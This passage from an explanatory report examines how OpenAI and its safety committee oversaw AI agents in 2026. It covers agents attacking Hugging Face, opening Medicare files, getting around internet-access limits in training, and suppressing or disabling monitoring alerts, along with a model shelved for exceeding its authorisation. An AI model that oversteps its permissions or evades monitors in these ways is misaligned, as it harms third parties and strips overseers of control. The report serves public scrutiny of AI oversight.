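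The outside investigation also shows how hard it is to review agents' activity after the fact. Mother Jones reports that three researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If the researchers had split these between them and read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

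### The Medicare files

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an AI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure, but doesn't say who discovered it or whether the agent was in testing, training or public use. It is also unclear whether any committee acted.

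The 84 days in the Australian case can't be compared directly with the nine days in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents, while the 84 days ran until the government heard about the incident and could include weeks when someone knew but hadn't yet told the government. Whatever the cause of the delay, the government can't check which files the agent opened or warn the people they concern until it knows about the incident.

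Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic and Meta models also gained access to other organisations' systems during work that should have been isolated. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. These incidents suggest that oversight before release was weak across the industry, as OpenAI maintains.

### Slowed training and a shelved model

OpenAI acted earlier with Astra, its next major model. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out, after internal tests, that Astra had critical hacking abilities, the most serious level in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

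OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did have critical abilities but that its new safeguards were good enough for release. Astra was in development throughout, and OpenAI's own evaluations had prompted the concern. *Path to Astra* describes these decisions without naming the Safety and Security Committee.

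Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had to invent the safeguards as it went along. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, called for an update before any model reached the critical level, but OpenAI designated Astra as critical without updating the framework. The company had promised on 18 August to update it. Choosing safeguards late is risky because a company with a finished product and impatient customers may settle for whatever safeguards it has.

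Under one of the new safeguards, if OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in its coding agent, the user may have to review the suspicious action before the agent continues. For software that connects to the model directly, the task stops without this review. OpenAI expects some false alarms, so the review step will let users continue legitimate work that the monitor interrupts. But frequent false alarms would lead to approval fatigue.

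OpenAI intervened again in September. It stopped an agent's training run after the agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September, the company had paused other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so the training run may not have been the only reason.

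Three days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. It isn't clear whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for the September pause or the shelving, or only learned of them.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of making AI agents without enough safeguards and monitoring to protect users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

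A court is more independent of OpenAI than any body in the table above, because OpenAI can't choose the judge, set the judge's budget or decline to follow an order. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. A court may be able to impose lasting rules, but it can't replace someone with the power to stop a test the same day.

Bonta also claims that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct its models' behaviour, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

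### Stopped releases and late discoveries

| Event | Stage | Who noticed | Who acted | Known part of the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Testing | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face reported the attack | OpenAI | Oversees the investigation |
| Medicare files, June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Astra's hacking ability, August | Development | OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI slowed the model's development | None known |
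| Agent in a training run, September | Training | Unclear | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused wider work | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Testing before release | OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI shelved the model | None known |

On a favourable reading of these events, oversight worked. OpenAI found serious problems in two models before releasing them. It slowed one and shelved the other, although it had customers waiting and rivals close behind. The company had also learned since April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users despite its testers' doubts. The Safety and Security Committee had already delayed at least two models.

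Others can reasonably conclude that oversight failed. OpenAI's staff missed or dismissed warnings for two months, and the company recognised its agents' attack only after the victim had announced it. The Australian government waited 84 days for news of its files. Several improved safeguards came after the harm they might have prevented.

Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different problems. In 2026, OpenAI did fairly well at assessing lasting properties of its models before release, such as skill at hacking, and badly at noticing and stopping attacks during tests. A company can schedule tests for a lasting property and take its time deciding what to do about the results. An attack during a test has no scheduled review, so someone has to notice it among thousands of harmless events, understand it and have the authority to stop it, perhaps on a weekend.

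A committee whose main power is to halt releases can do little to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened when no release was pending. If the company behind Ana's assistant let a new version practise on real shops, that version could start hundreds of unwanted subscriptions before the committee had a launch to review. The committee would also need authority over risky tests and a rule requiring staff to report certain events to it within a day.

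The favourable reading is also better supported for OpenAI's managers than for its committee. The company's technical staff ran the tests, and the public accounts attribute most of the decisions to the company. The committee may have privately insisted on every pause, or it may have learned of the pauses afterwards. If managers made these decisions alone, the public was relying on their judgement, and different managers under more financial pressure might decide differently.

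### What companies choose to disclose

The public record could make a company's oversight look better or worse than it is. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year. Its monitors stop 95 within minutes, it finds three more after a week, and outsiders discover the other two. Its oversight will look hopeless if only the last two become public, and excellent if it publishes only the 95. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents isn't enough to judge OpenAI's oversight, because the reports of his lawsuit don't include how many the company caught quickly or how much harm each one did.

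In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta's lawsuit cites both publications. A company whose reports are used against it in court may publish less next time, which is an argument for making reports compulsory, so that a candid company isn't at a disadvantage.

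OpenAI must also publish an annual report on progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain wants the first one to explain how and when the Safety and Security Committee has used its authority, what staff and access it has, and how the company told it about incidents. OpenAI could answer much of this without revealing how any attack worked. For each incident, it could give the dates when the problem began, an employee or monitor detected it, the committee heard of it, and someone stopped it. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders know most of these dates, but not when the committee first heard of the problem.
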